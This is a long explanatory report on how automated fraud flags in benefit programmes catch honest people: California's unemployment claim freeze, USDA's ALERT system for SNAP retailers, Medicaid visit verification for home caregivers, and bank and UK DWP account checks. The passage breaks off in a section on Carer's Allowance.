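In December 2020 the Employment Development Department, California's unemployment agency, had a contractor screen nearly 10 million claims from the pandemic. The department then stopped payment on 1.1 million of them without warning the claimants. To get their money, people had to prove who they were through ID.me, an online identity service. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *LAO Report Overview* (2022), more than 600,000 people with legitimate claims did so, after weeks of missed payments.

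The department had suspended 1.4 million claims in all and directed the claimants of 1.1 million of them to verify their identity. It began sending notices on 6 January 2021. In *Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD* (2021), the Legislative Analyst's Office suggested that the department could have given people three weeks to respond before suspending their claims. In 2022 the office proposed thirty days. A grace period would have let criminals collect benefits for a few more weeks, but it would also have spared hundreds of thousands of unemployed people a sudden loss of income.

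The screening software came from Pondera, which Thomson Reuters had bought earlier that year. Thomson Reuters (2021) advertised it to unemployment agencies as a way to find "clusters of suspicious activity" and offered help with fraud involving collusion. According to the California Employment Development Department's *Fraud Tools Assessment*, which state law requires, the software can search current claimants for shared home, internet and email addresses, for people who have died, and for matching patterns of behaviour, and it can raise an alert on each.

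Nobody outside the department and its contractor knows how much these alerts contributed to the freeze. In January 2021 the Legislative Analyst's Office could not establish what criteria the state had used or who had decided to suspend the claims. The department's assessment omits details of its methods, as the law allows, so that criminals cannot study them. The department itself lacked some of the details, which it said were proprietary, and it wrote that it would ask for new contract terms to get full access. EPIC, an American privacy advocacy group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that Thomson Reuters kept control of the source code under most of its contracts, so that often neither agencies nor claimants knew what had triggered an alert.

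So clustering cannot explain all of the 600,000. Some probably had a helper or lived at a crowded address, while others may have had a mismatched name or some other trait. The department adjusted its rules in January 2022 and expected the new rules to affect fewer legitimate claimants, which suggests it found some of the original rules too broad.

### Why 45% is the most the precision could be

If 600,000 of the 1.1 million claims were legitimate, at most 500,000 were fraudulent, so precision was at most about 45%. It was that high only if everyone who failed to verify was a fraudster.

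The department's own count from February 2021 makes this very unlikely. Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* reports that about 409,000 people had verified their identities by then, and 454,000 had never opened the email asking them to. Another 71,000 had given up or could not verify, and 10,000 had started but not finished. The department classed 67,000 claims as known or suspected fraud, about 6% of the 1.1 million.

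A year later, the number who had verified had reached 600,000. So more than a quarter of the claims that still looked doubtful in February 2021, nearly 200,000, turned out to be legitimate.

The precision is therefore somewhere between a small fraction and 45%. In the department's defence, verification does not rule out every kind of fraud, since a person can prove her identity and still lie about having lost her job. However, the department was looking for stolen identities, and the Legislative Analyst's Office accepts the verified claims as legitimate.

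The freeze also covers only part of what the software flagged. TPG Online Daily, a local news site, reported that the software had marked 3.5 million claims as potentially fraudulent and that the department had already disqualified about 1.9 million of them. If most of those were frauds, the software was more accurate than the freeze suggests, but the department often disqualified people for reasons unrelated to fraud. During the pandemic it rejected 3.4 million claims because it had not received or processed the documents it had asked for. At the time, each field office held an average of 450 pounds of unopened post, and fewer than 1% of callers reached a member of staff. About 200,000 of these people appealed, and the appeals board overturned the department's decision in 78% of cases. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the overturn rate for all 3.4 million would probably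 have been lower.

### How much fraud did the department prevent?

At a legislative hearing in February 2022, Nancy Farias, the department's director, said that California had stopped $120 billion in attempted fraud over two years and had failed to stop $20 billion (KPBS, *Anti-unemployment fraud measures in California face scrutiny*, 2022). In the same article, Chas Alamo of the Legislative Analyst's Office argued that the programme behind nearly all of the fraud had closed and that new anti-fraud contracts would delay payments. Farias thought it dangerous to assume that the fraud was over.

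The $120 billion is two thirds of all the benefits that California paid during the pandemic. In its assessment, the department credits the Thomson Reuters software with preventing far less: 703,378 frauds worth $6.1 billion in 2020, 247,220 worth $4.4 billion in 2021, and 50,725 worth $126 million in 2022. The department installed the software only in December 2020, so a large part of the 2020 figure must come from the mass review. By February 2021, it had identified only 67,000 known or suspected frauds in that review.

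The department's estimates depend heavily on how it treats workers who don't reply. It put fraud in the regular state programme at $1.3 billion, counting a claim as fraudulent if the worker did not confirm their identity when asked. The Legislative Analyst's Office said that many workers had already used up their benefits and had nothing to gain from replying, and that others had tried to send documents and given up. Its alternative estimate, based on a review that the governor had commissioned, is the $100 million mentioned earlier. The office calls even the department's figure for the federal programmes a count of suspected fraud, but it agrees that most of the fraud happened there.

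ID.me's figures raise a similar difficulty. Of the 7.8 million people who used the service between October 2020 and December 2022, 4.1 million verified successfully, 2.6 million failed and 1.1 million gave up. The company estimated that it had blocked 2,638,764 fraudulent users, about 14,000 more than the number who failed and equal to 71% of everyone who did not verify. But some honest applicants had to complete a live video interview, which required good broadband and, in early 2022, an average wait of 76 minutes.

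Later the department froze about 345,000 disability claims and announced that it suspected 98% of the 27,000 medical providers associated with them. The Ukiah Daily Journal's *California EDD besieged with more fraud attempts* reports that 485 providers had verified their identities by then. The department's figure matches the share that had not, which was 26,515 providers, or 98%. The true share of fraudulent providers may still have been very high, since honest doctors have a reason to respond and can do so more easily than most unemployed workers.

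### The fraud that got through

Organised fraud was real, and the department lost a lot of money by reacting slowly. The California State Auditor's *Significant Weaknesses in EDD's Approach to Fraud Prevention* (2021) found that, of the $111 billion the department paid in the first ten months of the pandemic, $10.4 billion went to claims whose owners it later could not identify. That total includes claims from an unknown number of honest people who did not reply. Other evidence points more clearly to fraud. The department paid about $810 million on 45,000 claims that matched the details of people in prison or jail. One person who had recently moved house received more than 65 letters from the department, addressed to at least 15 other people.

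The department did not look for suspicious addresses until September 2020. It then listed 26,000 of them, with 555,000 claims, but stopped payment only on a separate list of 10,000 addresses with 250,000 claims. The second list included the address with more than 1,700 claims. One address that the department left alone had more than 80 claims, and the department could not verify the identity of more than 70 of the claimants. It had paid over $300,000 on the other 12 claims. The auditor considered those very likely to be fraudulent too.

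This is guilt by association, and the inference is reasonable here because nearly nine in ten of the neighbouring claims had failed a check. But a shelter whose residents rarely see their post might produce a similar record, and someone could have visited the building to find out whether it was one.

Economists have tried to measure the fraud without relying on who answered the department's letters. *Unemployment Insurance Fraud in the Debit Card Market* (Khetan, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2024) used 35 million US debit card transactions and grouped the cards by features such as how much unemployment benefit each received, how quickly the holder withdrew it in cash, and whether wages were still arriving. Two of the five groups looked like identity theft, and they received 11.3% of the benefits. That share of the $289.7 billion that the two main pandemic programmes paid nationally is $32.7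 billion.

Thirty states introduced identity checks at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in payments in states that had adopted the checks with changes in states that had not yet done so. Payments to suspicious cards fell by 27%, and payments to other cards did not fall significantly. This is good evidence that the checks stop real fraud with only a modest burden on most applicants. It does not show how many honest people were in the suspicious groups. A caregiver who withdraws her father's whole benefit in cash would look suspicious, and if an identity check cut him off, that would count as a success in the study. The study also concerns checks on applicants in general, whereas California cut off people who were already living on the money because they had been flagged.

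### Flags that nobody follows up

To improve a rule, an agency needs to know how many of its flags were right, how many staff overturned, and, from a random sample, how many frauds the rule missed. The State Auditor found that the department had not measured how well any of its fraud tools worked, although state law required periodic reviews. The department also treated people who never replied as evidence that it had deterred fraud.

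Suppose the agency in the first example writes to all 35,700 people with a shared device. Half of the honest ones prove their identity, and none of the fraudsters do. That leaves 14,850 honest people and 6,000 fraudsters who have not answered. If the agency records all of them as fraud, its precision appears to be 58%, when it is really 17%. If it also keeps no record of the flags it overturned, its files contain 20,850 flagged claims from shared devices, all marked as fraud. Software trained on those files would treat a shared device as almost certain proof of fraud and flag the next library session with more confidence.

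California's department later began comparing the software's flags with its own final decision on each claim. This is the right kind of test, but mistakes in those decisions can make it less accurate. For example, if the department disqualifies an honest person for not replying, the comparison may count the flag as correct.

Missing records also make it hard to undo a mistake. In September 2020 the department told Bank of America, which issued its benefit cards, to freeze 344,000 accounts. When claimants protested, the department asked the bank to unfreeze them all. The bank refused to release any account until the department verified its owner, and by 10 December the department had verified about 7,500 people. A consultant had rated 72,000 of the accounts as low risk. The department had no central list of frozen accounts, so it could not reliably find the remaining honest owners.

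Federal auditors have had to reconstruct outcomes by asking states about individual claimants. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2025) did this for people who had used email domains associated with fraud, and its companion audit, also titled *COVID-19* (2025), did so for people whose Social Security numbers appeared on claims in several states. The Dallas Express, a Texas news site, reported the results of another audit in the series, on the Social Security numbers of people who had died.

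| Warning sign | Cases tested | Benefits paid | Share of the money that states confirmed as fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email domain associated with fraud | 168 | $591,045 | 14% |
| Claims in several states | 181 | $1.6 million | 25% |
| Social Security number of a dead person | 185 | $586,782 | 52% |

These measures of precision are rough because they count money rather than people, the first two samples came from the states with the highest payments per flagged claimant, and the auditors did not check whether each state had decided correctly. States with poor investigations may have missed some fraud. The ranking is still plausible, because an honest helper might well set up a client's email account on an unfamiliar service but has no reason to use a dead person's number. In the audit of claims in several states, only 13% of the confirmed fraud involved people who had filed in more than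 one state. The rest had other causes, including identity theft, so the flag often caught a different kind of fraud from the one it was meant to detect.

States had not reported any of these results to the federal government in a form that could improve the matching. Many states use a shared database, the Integrity Data Hub, to compare claims across state lines. It flagged such claims more than 1.2 million times between March and October 2020. The Labor Department judged the database's effectiveness by how many claims states submitted and how many it flagged. In September 2022 the inspector general recommended requiring states to send back the outcomes of their investigations. The department offered to collect the results through revised reports instead, but it had not put the recommendation into effect by June 2025.

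## Small shops flagged for food stamp fraud

The US government also screens the shops where people spend their benefits. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly known as food stamps, gives low-income households money each month on a payment card for buying food. The Food and Nutrition Service, an agency of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), decides which shops may accept the card.

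The most serious fraud is trafficking, which means exchanging benefits for cash or anything else that isn't eligible food. For example, a customer who needs rent money may let a shopkeeper charge $200 to her card and give her $100 in cash. She takes no groceries, and the shopkeeper keeps the other $100. The usual penalty is a permanent ban from the programme, even for a first offence.

Small grocers also help their customers by taking phone orders, driving them home and selling to regulars on credit. These favours change the times and amounts of card payments, which are most of the data available to the government's software.

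### What ALERT looks for

ALERT, the Anti-Fraud Locator Using Electronic Benefit Retailer Transactions, is a computer system that analyses SNAP payments. Its data include the shop, household, amount and time of each payment, but not what was bought. It rates shops by how many unusual payments they process.

| Pattern | How trafficking can cause it | How honest trade can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Large payments | A customer sells most of a month's benefits at once | A family buys rice and halal meat in bulk, or pays off a month's credit |
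| Payments in quick succession | There are no groceries to add up or bag | Several families arrive in one car to collect orders they phoned in |
| Repeated use of one card | The shop splits a large sum into smaller ones | A customer forgets something, or drops in twice a day |
| Totals ending in the same cents | The two sides agree on a round sum | The shop sets its prices in whole dollars |

In *Hajifarah v. United States*, Judge George Singal listed the limits ALERT applied to a shop in Lewiston, Maine, in 2009. ALERT flagged any two payments less than eight minutes apart, any two by the same household within 24 hours, and any payment above $120, which was four times the average payment at a Maine convenience store. A USDA analyst who had worked with ALERT for more than a decade testified in 2017 that he had no idea who first set its parameters, according to The Intercept's *How an Algorithm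 Kicks Small Businesses Out of the Food Stamps Program*.

A 24-hour limit can flag a lot of ordinary shopping. Raul Barrios, who visits small New York groceries for the anti-hunger group City Harvest, told The Intercept that a neighbour could trigger it by buying milk in the morning and a bottle of water later in the day. He also thought that owners who round prices to the nearest 50 cents probably trigger the check for repeated cents values.

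Repeated cents in payment totals mean little without knowing a shop's prices. The Maine shop priced its goods in whole dollars, so investigators were suspicious of totals ending in 99 cents. The government argued the opposite about Grocery Plus, a Cambodian shop in Seattle, saying that 112 whole-dollar payments looked suspicious because most prices there ended in odd cents such as 99.

One purchase can also match several patterns. A household in Maine made two payments of $199.99 within 37 seconds, which broke all three limits Singal recorded. In *Muna Halal Market v. Retailer Operations Division*, a decision about a San Diego shop, USDA reasoned that the case for trafficking becomes more convincing as unusual patterns appear on several of its lists. But a family that collects a large phone order and then pays separately for a few extras can appear on every list after one visit.

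ALERT's flags are the first step in an investigation, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri (2021) described in a case about Euclid Market, a small St. Louis grocery. ALERT produces a watch list, and a screening branch picks shops from it to investigate. A specialist then studies the shop's payments and social media posts, photos of the shop, data on comparable shops, and where else the shop's customers buy food. If the specialist suspects trafficking, the agency sends the owner a charge letter that lists the suspicious payments.

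### Three Somali grocers in Seattle

In 2002 USDA barred three Somali-owned shops in Seattle from accepting food stamps (The Seattle Times, *USDA disqualifies three Somalian markets from accepting federal food stamps*). In its letter to one shop, the department objected to payments of several hundred dollars, some for whole dollar amounts, when the average for such markets in Washington state was $13.83. It also objected that several households had made large purchases within minutes of one another, although the shop had only one cash register. A USDA spokeswoman said she had never understood how anyone could add up $150 of groceries so fast.

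Ahmed Sheik-Mohamud, who ran one of the shops, said that families came once a month, sometimes together in one car, and phoned ahead to order a certain dollar amount of beef or goat, which he had ready when they arrived. A family that orders $100 of goat makes a large, quick, round payment, and two families sharing a car make two such payments.

USDA later accepted that the suspicious patterns reflected cultural practices and lifted the ban on two of the three grocers, according to *Public's questions leave bitter taste for Seattle's small Somalian community* (Davila, 2002). Only two had asked for a review by the time The Seattle Times reported the bans. The authorities did not prosecute anyone in Seattle.

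The bans on the grocers caused a public protest. Federal agents investigating the financing of terrorism had raided a money-transfer business next to one of the shops in November 2001. In Densho's *Pramila Jaypal Interview II* (2004), an oral history, the campaigner Pramila Jayapal recalled that a major law firm took the grocers' case for free. She also said that seven halal groceries around the country had received identical letters, and that all of them stood next to money-transfer businesses the government had raided. USDA denied targeting Somalis and said its investigations began with payment data, which do not show who owns a shop. Jayapal's organisation was campaigning for the grocers, and the government never admitted a connection. If she was right, payment patterns were only part of the reason for the letters, but USDA's conclusion still shows that honest trade can produce such patterns.

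The law did not allow the grocers to recover their lost sales. The Treasury did pay the owner of the Maka Mini Market $75,000 in 2004, but that was for the raid in which agents emptied his shop, according to the ACLU's *Somali Merchants in Seattle Receive Compensation for Government Abuses* (2004).

### Groceries on credit in New York

Porfirio Mejia owned a grocery in Washington Heights, in northern Manhattan, where more than half of the customers paid with SNAP. He let regulars take food on credit and delivered to elderly neighbours who paid when their benefits arrived. Customers who settled several weeks' bills at once made single payments of hundreds of dollars, which ALERT flagged as unusually large.

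Mejia admits that he broke the programme's rule against giving SNAP customers informal credit, but a customer who pays for last month's rice with this month's benefits has still spent them on food. The agency accused him of trafficking, and The Intercept reported that the agency presented no evidence that he had traded cash for benefits.

Mejia collected letters from more than thirty neighbours to explain the system. The agency wanted itemised receipts for the flagged purchases, but Mejia could not supply them because his cash registers had printed only totals. The agency banned him permanently, and he lost 35 to 40 percent of his income. He cut his employees' hours and began working 14 or 15 hours a day himself. He decided a lawyer would cost too much.

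His letters could not prove his innocence, since customers who had sold their benefits would also have had a reason to write. But the agency could have phoned some of the thirty and asked what they had bought and when they had paid. Matching answers from separate households would have been harder to fake than a letter.

### Twenty reversals in 1,283 reviews

Once the agency charges a shop, the shop almost always loses. The Intercept reported that in 2017 only 4% of shops nationwide persuaded the agency to drop the case by replying to the charge letter. Shops had ten days to reply unless they got an extension. They requested 1,283 administrative reviews that year, and 20 (about 1.6%) ended in a reversal. Gilda Torres, a USDA section chief for part of the north-east, testified that her office sent charge letters to more than 95% of the flagged shops referred to it. Every case that reached her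 from 2015 to 2017 ended in a permanent ban. OFW Law, a firm that defends retailers, cites testimony that one section chief's team charged more than 3,000 shops based on payment patterns between 2005 and 2017 and permanently banned all but one. The remaining shop paid a $59,000 penalty.

We would expect figures like these if the specialists were nearly always right, but also if honest shops could rarely produce the documents the agency wanted. The agency sometimes finds its own evidence too weak, as in USDA's *E&B Food Market v. Retailer Operations Division*, which reversed a permanent ban.

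The agency also sent undercover buyers to shops 5,557 times in 2017. Fewer than 6% of these checks found trafficking, and fewer than half found any violation. The two methods covered different shops, and a trafficker may refuse to deal with a stranger, so these results do not show that 94% of ALERT's flags were wrong.

Nobody has published a reliable error rate. Barrios guessed that up to half of the shops banned on ALERT's evidence had not committed fraud. *It's Not a SNAP* (2026), in the convenience store trade magazine *NACS Magazine*, says that USDA wrongly charges one shop in seven, but gives no source. It also says that the department has never tested its method on shops known to be honest. Such a test matters because trafficking is uncommon (USDA estimated it at about 1.5% of benefits in 2014), and searching for rare fraud produces many false positives.

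Enforcement has since grown. USDA's *Break the Rules, Pay the Price* (2026) reports 14,608 completed investigations, 2,136 disqualifications and 1,463 warning letters in the 2025 fiscal year, among 265,427 authorised shops. It does not state how many disqualifications began with ALERT. NACS Magazine reports that USDA sanctioned 795 shops for trafficking in the 2024 fiscal year and let only six avoid a permanent ban, because they already had acceptable anti-fraud training. It also says USDA finds most trafficking shops through data analysis.

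Many other bans come from undercover purchases. *Federal Government Abruptly Cut These Hawaiʻi Markets From Food Stamps Program* (Hay, 2026) describes a shop that lost its authorisation because a cashier let an inspector buy coconut oil for skin, which SNAP does not cover, instead of coconut oil for cooking.

In March 2022 the agency withdrew hundreds of charges and disqualifications that came from undercover stings in which investigators offered shop clerks cheap Red Bull and other goods, according to OFW Law's *Oh SNAP! FNS Rescinds Hundreds of SNAP Retailer Disqualifications*. The withdrawals are therefore not evidence of errors by ALERT.

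### The shop must disprove the pattern

Congress allows the agency to ban a shop based on payment records, without catching anyone in the act. The owner can sue in federal court, where a judge reviews the facts from scratch, but the owner must prove that trafficking probably did not happen. Dutch parents faced a similar burden in the childcare benefits scandal.

A shopkeeper accused of food stamp fraud has to explain the payment records, but when a state accuses a customer, the state has to prove the fraud. Kentucky has brought hundreds of cases against SNAP recipients that relied heavily on their payment records, according to Fortune (2025). In 2023 a judge ruled for a single mother because the state lacked clear and convincing evidence that she had intentionally trafficked her benefits.

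Singal's ruling in Maine shows that a case based on patterns can be strong. The owners of the African Store, a couple from Somalia, told the court that Somali families are large and buy in bulk, and that customers bought more when offered a lift home. But the shop was about 16 by 30 feet, had one small counter and sold no fresh meat. One household had spent $549.88 in three payments within 32 minutes. A customer testified that a $399.99 payment should have been $39.99, but she had never received a refund, and nobody could explain why she had paid another $199.99 less than two minutes later. Singal accepted that cultural differences might explain a few of the payments, but upheld the ban. The Seattle grocers who won their cases sold halal meat, which made large bills there much easier to believe.

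In 2025 a Providence convenience store called GI Joes lost *Wahby v. United States* without a trial in the U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island. The owner objected that the government had no undercover purchase, witness, video or admission, and relied only on patterns. The court held that the patterns were enough unless he could rebut them. His own paperwork also hurt his case, because he had bought 30 containers of infant formula over six months but submitted receipts for the sale of 67. He could not have sold that much unless he already had a large stock. This mismatch is better evidence than the speed of a payment, because honest shops can also be quick.

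Euclid Market did better on appeal. After a two-day trial, a district judge ruled against the grocery because it had not produced evidence for each payment listed in its charge letter. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, which includes Missouri, held that the judge had used the wrong standard, as OFW Law's *Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals Holds Transaction-Specific Evidence Is Not Required* explains.

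In *Rith et al v. United States of America* (2020), the Grocery Plus case, Judge Barbara Rothstein had taken the stricter view that a shop must refute every payment the government cites. Read literally, this means an owner who explained 111 of the 112 whole-dollar payments would still lose. Hardly any small shop could meet that standard, because few customers remember one grocery bill from months ago.

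Even under the easier standard, an owner needs evidence, not just plausible explanations. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the west coast, upheld another ban in *Brothers Market LLC No. 2 v. USA* (Judge Johnstone, 2026). The court cited more than 600 unusually large payments in six months, and nearly 200 that used up all or almost all of a household's monthly benefits. It found that the owner had not raised a genuine dispute about them.

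The San Diego halal market's case shows what evidence USDA wants. The shop sold meat in $10, $15 and $20 packages and whole goats for $150 or more, and USDA accepted that these prices could explain its whole-dollar totals. USDA did not accept that customers had phoned in their orders, because the shop could not produce customer statements or the order slips it said its staff filled in. Its till receipts described every item as "GROCERY", and its invoices did not show that it had bought enough food to cover its SNAP sales. USDA upheld the ban. An honest shop with poor records could fail these tests, though it would be odd for it to lack invoices for much of its stock.

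### Who decides, and when trafficking is real

USDA told The Intercept that its staff, not ALERT, decide whether to investigate and charge a shop. They also consider complaints, the owner's history and reports of visits to the shop. Singal likewise found that ALERT does not conclude that trafficking has occurred. However, Torres testified that the analysis behind a charge is based mainly on ALERT data, and that agency staff do not usually visit the shop. Contractors visit instead, sometimes months before the charge, to measure the floor and photograph the stock.

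A visit gives independent evidence of whether a shop could have made the sales, but it cannot show whether a particular payment bought food. Asking the cardholder would be the equivalent of the independent check that unemployment offices must make on a database match. The specialist in the Maine case visited the shop twice and spoke to one of the owners. She did not interview any customers or send an undercover buyer, although she had done both in other cases.

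Some shops do traffic benefits on a large scale. Alpha News reports that a court convicted the owner of a small Boston convenience store of trafficking almost $7 million in benefits. The shop reportedly had higher SNAP sales than full-size supermarkets, which phone orders and shared cars could not explain.

In Minneapolis, prosecutors charged a grocer with fraud involving $1.1 million in SNAP payments, according to Fox 9's *Minneapolis grocer charged in $1.1 million SNAP fraud scheme*, which reports a charge and not a conviction. This case also began with suspicious payments, which Walmart's investigators noticed at the company's Sam's Club stores. The police then watched the grocer buy stock with other people's cards and confirmed the trips with video and GPS data. They also interviewed more than two dozen cardholders, many of whom said they had lost their cards or had never used them at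 those stores.

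## Caregivers: visits, money and medicines handled for someone else

Caregiving leaves odd records for much the same reason that selling groceries on credit does. The helper adapts to one person's needs, while the agency or company designs its checks around a standard routine. As a result, a home care worker's visits, a relative's use of a bank account and the prescriptions someone fills for a dependant can all look suspicious.

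### Clocking in at the client's home

Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, pays workers to help people wash, dress and eat at home. A 2016 federal law requires states to check these visits with electronic visit verification (EVV), which records the service, client, worker, date, place, and start and end times. States that don't comply lose some federal funding.

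Congress had reason to require electronic visit verification (EVV). *Impact of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) on Personal Care Services Workers* (Miller, Breslin and Chapman, 2021) reports that federal inspectors opened more than 200 investigations into fraud and into harm or neglect of patients in these services between late 2012 and 2016. The Congressional Budget Office expected EVV to save $290 million over ten years, or roughly $6 a year for each of the about 4.8 million people affected. Ohio alone had spent about $146 million on its system by late 2024, according to the Ohio Auditor of State's *Ohio Department of Medicaid Moving Toward Electronic Verification Requirement* (2024), yet more than half of the home health services that Medicaid paid for there in 2022 had no electronic check.

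*Colorado Could Improve Its Electronic Visit Verification System* (2026), by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), explains how workers record visits. On arrival, the worker opens a phone app or calls the system, which identifies the client by GPS or caller ID. The worker enters an identification number and confirms the service, and the system records the time. The worker checks out the same way. If the worker forgets or has no working phone, the employer types in the visit later and the system marks it as a manual entry.

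An exception is an alert that a record is incomplete or doesn't match the system's data. HHAeXchange (2026), a software company, lists seven exceptions for Minnesota, including a missed clock-in or clock-out, an unknown worker, a call from a number that isn't in the client's profile, GPS coordinates outside the permitted range, and a time entered by hand.

States draw the boundary around a client's home differently. In Ohio, clocking in more than 1,000 feet from the home or another approved address triggered an exception that someone had to review, according to the disability website The Mighty (2018). One worker told Miller and colleagues that her limit was 100 feet. In Texas, a worker outside the boundary must choose another location from a list, such as a relative's home (Texas HHS, *7000, Clock In and Clock Out Methods*).

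### A meal after the doctor's appointment

Kevin, a disabled man, and Melissa, the care worker who lives with him, went to a doctor's appointment that ran late. They stopped to eat on the way home, and Melissa clocked out there. The next morning her agency phoned to ask why she was clocking out at Pizza Hut. Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist who had reported on the Arkansas system, told the story to McCarty Carino (2021), *An app to track home health care aides has unintended effects*. The GPS location that triggered the flag was correct, but Melissa was doing her job, because Kevin's care plan covered meals, transport and medical appointments.

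In a 2020 survey by the National Council on Independent Living, a disability organisation, a third of clients using electronic visit verification (EVV) said they stayed at home more often because they feared the system would flag a visit as fraud and their worker would lose wages. The council opposes EVV, and its respondents may have had worse experiences than most users.

Alexandra Mateescu of the research institute Data & Society reached a similar conclusion in *Electronic Visit Verification*, which drew on interviews with advocates and with twenty workers and clients. She found that tracking workers also tracks their clients, and that the monitoring discouraged disabled and older people from living as they otherwise would. The institute's earlier essay, *When Verification is Also Surveillance* (2018), pointed out that for someone who is constantly out and about, much of life becomes an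 exception. A Massachusetts form had only two slots for places where a client received care.

Approving places in advance is only a limited help. Clients told Miller and colleagues that approvals took a long time, that case managers refused some places, and that they were afraid to ask for too many. Even when a care plan allowed help anywhere, shifts sometimes had to begin and end at home, which made it hard for a client to change workers during a day at the office. Other clients needed the toilet as soon as the worker arrived but had to wait while the worker logged in.

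Some of the people Miller and colleagues interviewed thought EVV made workers arrive on time, which matters most for older clients who can't keep track of visits themselves. It also produced better records than paper timesheets when it worked. The study included only twelve clients and eight workers, some of them recruited through disability groups and unions. Like Mateescu's research, it shows how the problems arise but not how common they are.

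The flags don't always stop a worker's pay. Arkansas told Eubanks that its location alerts were only informational. But other faults in the same rollout did delay pay. One client, LeDanté Walker, used up his savings to support his care worker after she didn't receive $900 for two weeks' work. The state said it had solved the problems, but Eubanks was still hearing from unpaid workers in late July 2021.

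### Caregivers who live with their clients

A daughter whom Medicaid pays to look after her father in the house they share doesn't travel to or from her shifts, so she can easily forget to clock out. She may also get up twice in the night to help him. Her records will have more gaps and manual corrections than those of a worker who visits from nine to eleven.

The location check also gives the state little evidence of care, because her phone is in the house whether she is bathing her father or asleep. Her hours can attract attention too. AHCCCS, Arizona's Medicaid agency, has a report on live-in caregivers whose visits exceed a set number of hours a week.

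Some states have exempted live-in caregivers for these reasons, but the exemptions are disappearing. The Ohio Department of Medicaid still grants an exemption to workers who live with the client and apply for it. Giv Healthcare's *Oklahoma ends EVV exemption for live-ins* reports that Oklahoma is withdrawing its exemption in line with new federal guidance. Virginia DMAS's *Electronic Visit Verification (EVV)*, a notice from the state's Medicaid agency, required all attendants to use an approved check-in method from 1 October 2026. In Missouri, Home State Health (2026), a Medicaid health plan, told providers it would not exempt live-in caregivers.

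### How many exceptions are fraud?

The inspector general's Colorado audit is the most detailed study of these records. Auditors examined 160 claims from the year to June 2024, each covering one or more visits, and found a problem with the electronic record in 91. In 62 of those 91, the employer had entered at least one visit by hand. In 16, nobody had followed up a GPS exception, and the auditors warned that those visits might never have happened.

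Colorado had more ordinary explanations. It blamed a software defect for the uncorrected GPS exceptions. On 17 other claims, a payment contractor's outdated process marked the location as wrong even though the GPS coordinates matched the client's home. In another case, the electronic records for five days named one worker, but the timesheets had another's signature. The employer said the first worker had car trouble and a colleague filled in. If so, the colleague apparently clocked in under the wrong name, which breaks the rules but doesn't cheat Medicaid.

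The auditors asked Colorado to repay an estimated $8 million for other errors, such as missing background checks and too many billed hours. They identified no fraud behind the manual entries or GPS exceptions, although they argued that the risk remained. The system could also miss a dishonest worker, because someone who phoned from their own home on an approved number would get a record showing the client's address.

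EVV records can still expose real abuse. Texas OIG's *OIG educates home health care providers about visit documentation* describes attendants who kept clocking in after the client had died. Rivkin Radler's *Electronic Visit Verification (EVV)*, a law firm's account of a New York audit, reports $9.7 million in payments for home services during patients' hospital stays. A hospital admission is much stronger evidence against a home visit than a phone located at a restaurant. The same audit found $14.5 billion in payments for 82 million personal care services with no matching visit record, but that figure mostly measures missing paperwork.

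States are nonetheless making payment depend on the match. Damon Terzaghi of the National Alliance for Care at Home, a trade association for home care providers, writes in *Medicaid and Electronic Visit Verification* (2026) that federal officials have encouraged states to refuse claims without a match and have urged Maine to investigate providers with unusually many manual entries. Missouri began refusing unmatched claims for personal care on 1 April 2026 (Missouri Department of Social Services, *EVV Claims Validation*). During a trial run, Missouri Medicaid Audit and Compliance (2026) found that most problems came from missing visit records. It suggested that some providers weren't using EVV, but also that software vendors might not be sending records to the state, or that providers were submitting claims before the records arrived.

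Ohio providers who had started matching passed 90% of the time on average, according to the Ohio Department of Medicaid's *News for Ohio Medicaid Providers* (2026). Most of the failures are probably mistakes, because fraud on that scale would be a much larger scandal than anyone has reported in the state.

Michigan's health department, MDHHS (2026), expects at least 85% of each provider's verified visits to be free of manual corrections every quarter. Colorado says that 19 to 25% of its visits are manual entries, so on these figures the state as a whole would miss Michigan's target. The target is harder to meet for a provider whose clients go out often or live where phone reception is poor, and it gives the provider a reason to discourage outings. Terzaghi's association also wants a GAO report on whether EVV has saved any money.

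### Logging in to a parent's bank account

Banks call it account takeover when a thief gains control of a customer's account. To detect it, they commonly compare each login with the customer's usual device, location and typing pattern. They become more suspicious if someone resets the password, changes the phone number or pays a new recipient.

Suppose a woman starts to manage her father's money after his stroke. She logs in from her own phone in another town, changes the contact number so that the security codes reach her, and pays a home care agency he has never used. A thief would take the same steps. The bank's software would correctly detect that someone other than the customer is logging in, but the login doesn't show whether he asked her to.

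Banks can't ignore such logins, because relatives also steal from older people. A power of attorney helps if the bank gives its holder a separate login, but many relatives never arrange one. Individual reports show that banks can lock out an honest relative, but the rate is unknown because banks rarely disclose it.

Britain has added a different kind of check, meant to find people whose bank accounts suggest that they don't qualify for their benefits. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) puts benefit fraud and error at £9.5 billion, including honest mistakes (Flanagan, *Can the DWP really check your bank account?*). A law passed in December 2025 lets the DWP demand information about accounts that receive Universal Credit, pension credit or employment and support allowance (Sullivan, *Benefits and banks*). Banks search their own data and report back (DWP, *Government response to the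 Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act*). The department won't get access to the accounts themselves, according to the UK government's *Bill overview factsheet*.

Universal Credit normally stops once a claimant has more than £16,000 in savings. A caregiver who claims it and keeps her mother's savings in the same account could appear to be over the limit, although the money isn't hers. An appointee, whom the DWP authorises to manage another person's benefits, may also receive that person's payments in their own account. *Briefing on the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill* (2025), by Big Brother Watch, which was campaigning against the bill, warned that the checks could reach people linked to a claimant's payments, potentially including appointees and landlords. The warning was based on a reading of the bill, not on actual cases. The powers are too new for anyone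 to know how many of the people they flag are honest.

### Carer's Allowance: the right person and a bad debt

Tens of thousands of British carers got into trouble with the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) over their own earnings, not because their money was confused with someone else's. Carer's Allowance pays people who look after someone for at least 35 hours a week. The rate was £83.30 a week in 2025, and a carer who earned even slightly over a fixed weekly limit lost the whole payment for that week. The DWP compares claims with tax records and receives an alert when a carer seems to be earning too much. This check matches records about one person and doesn't rely on clusters or shared identifiers.

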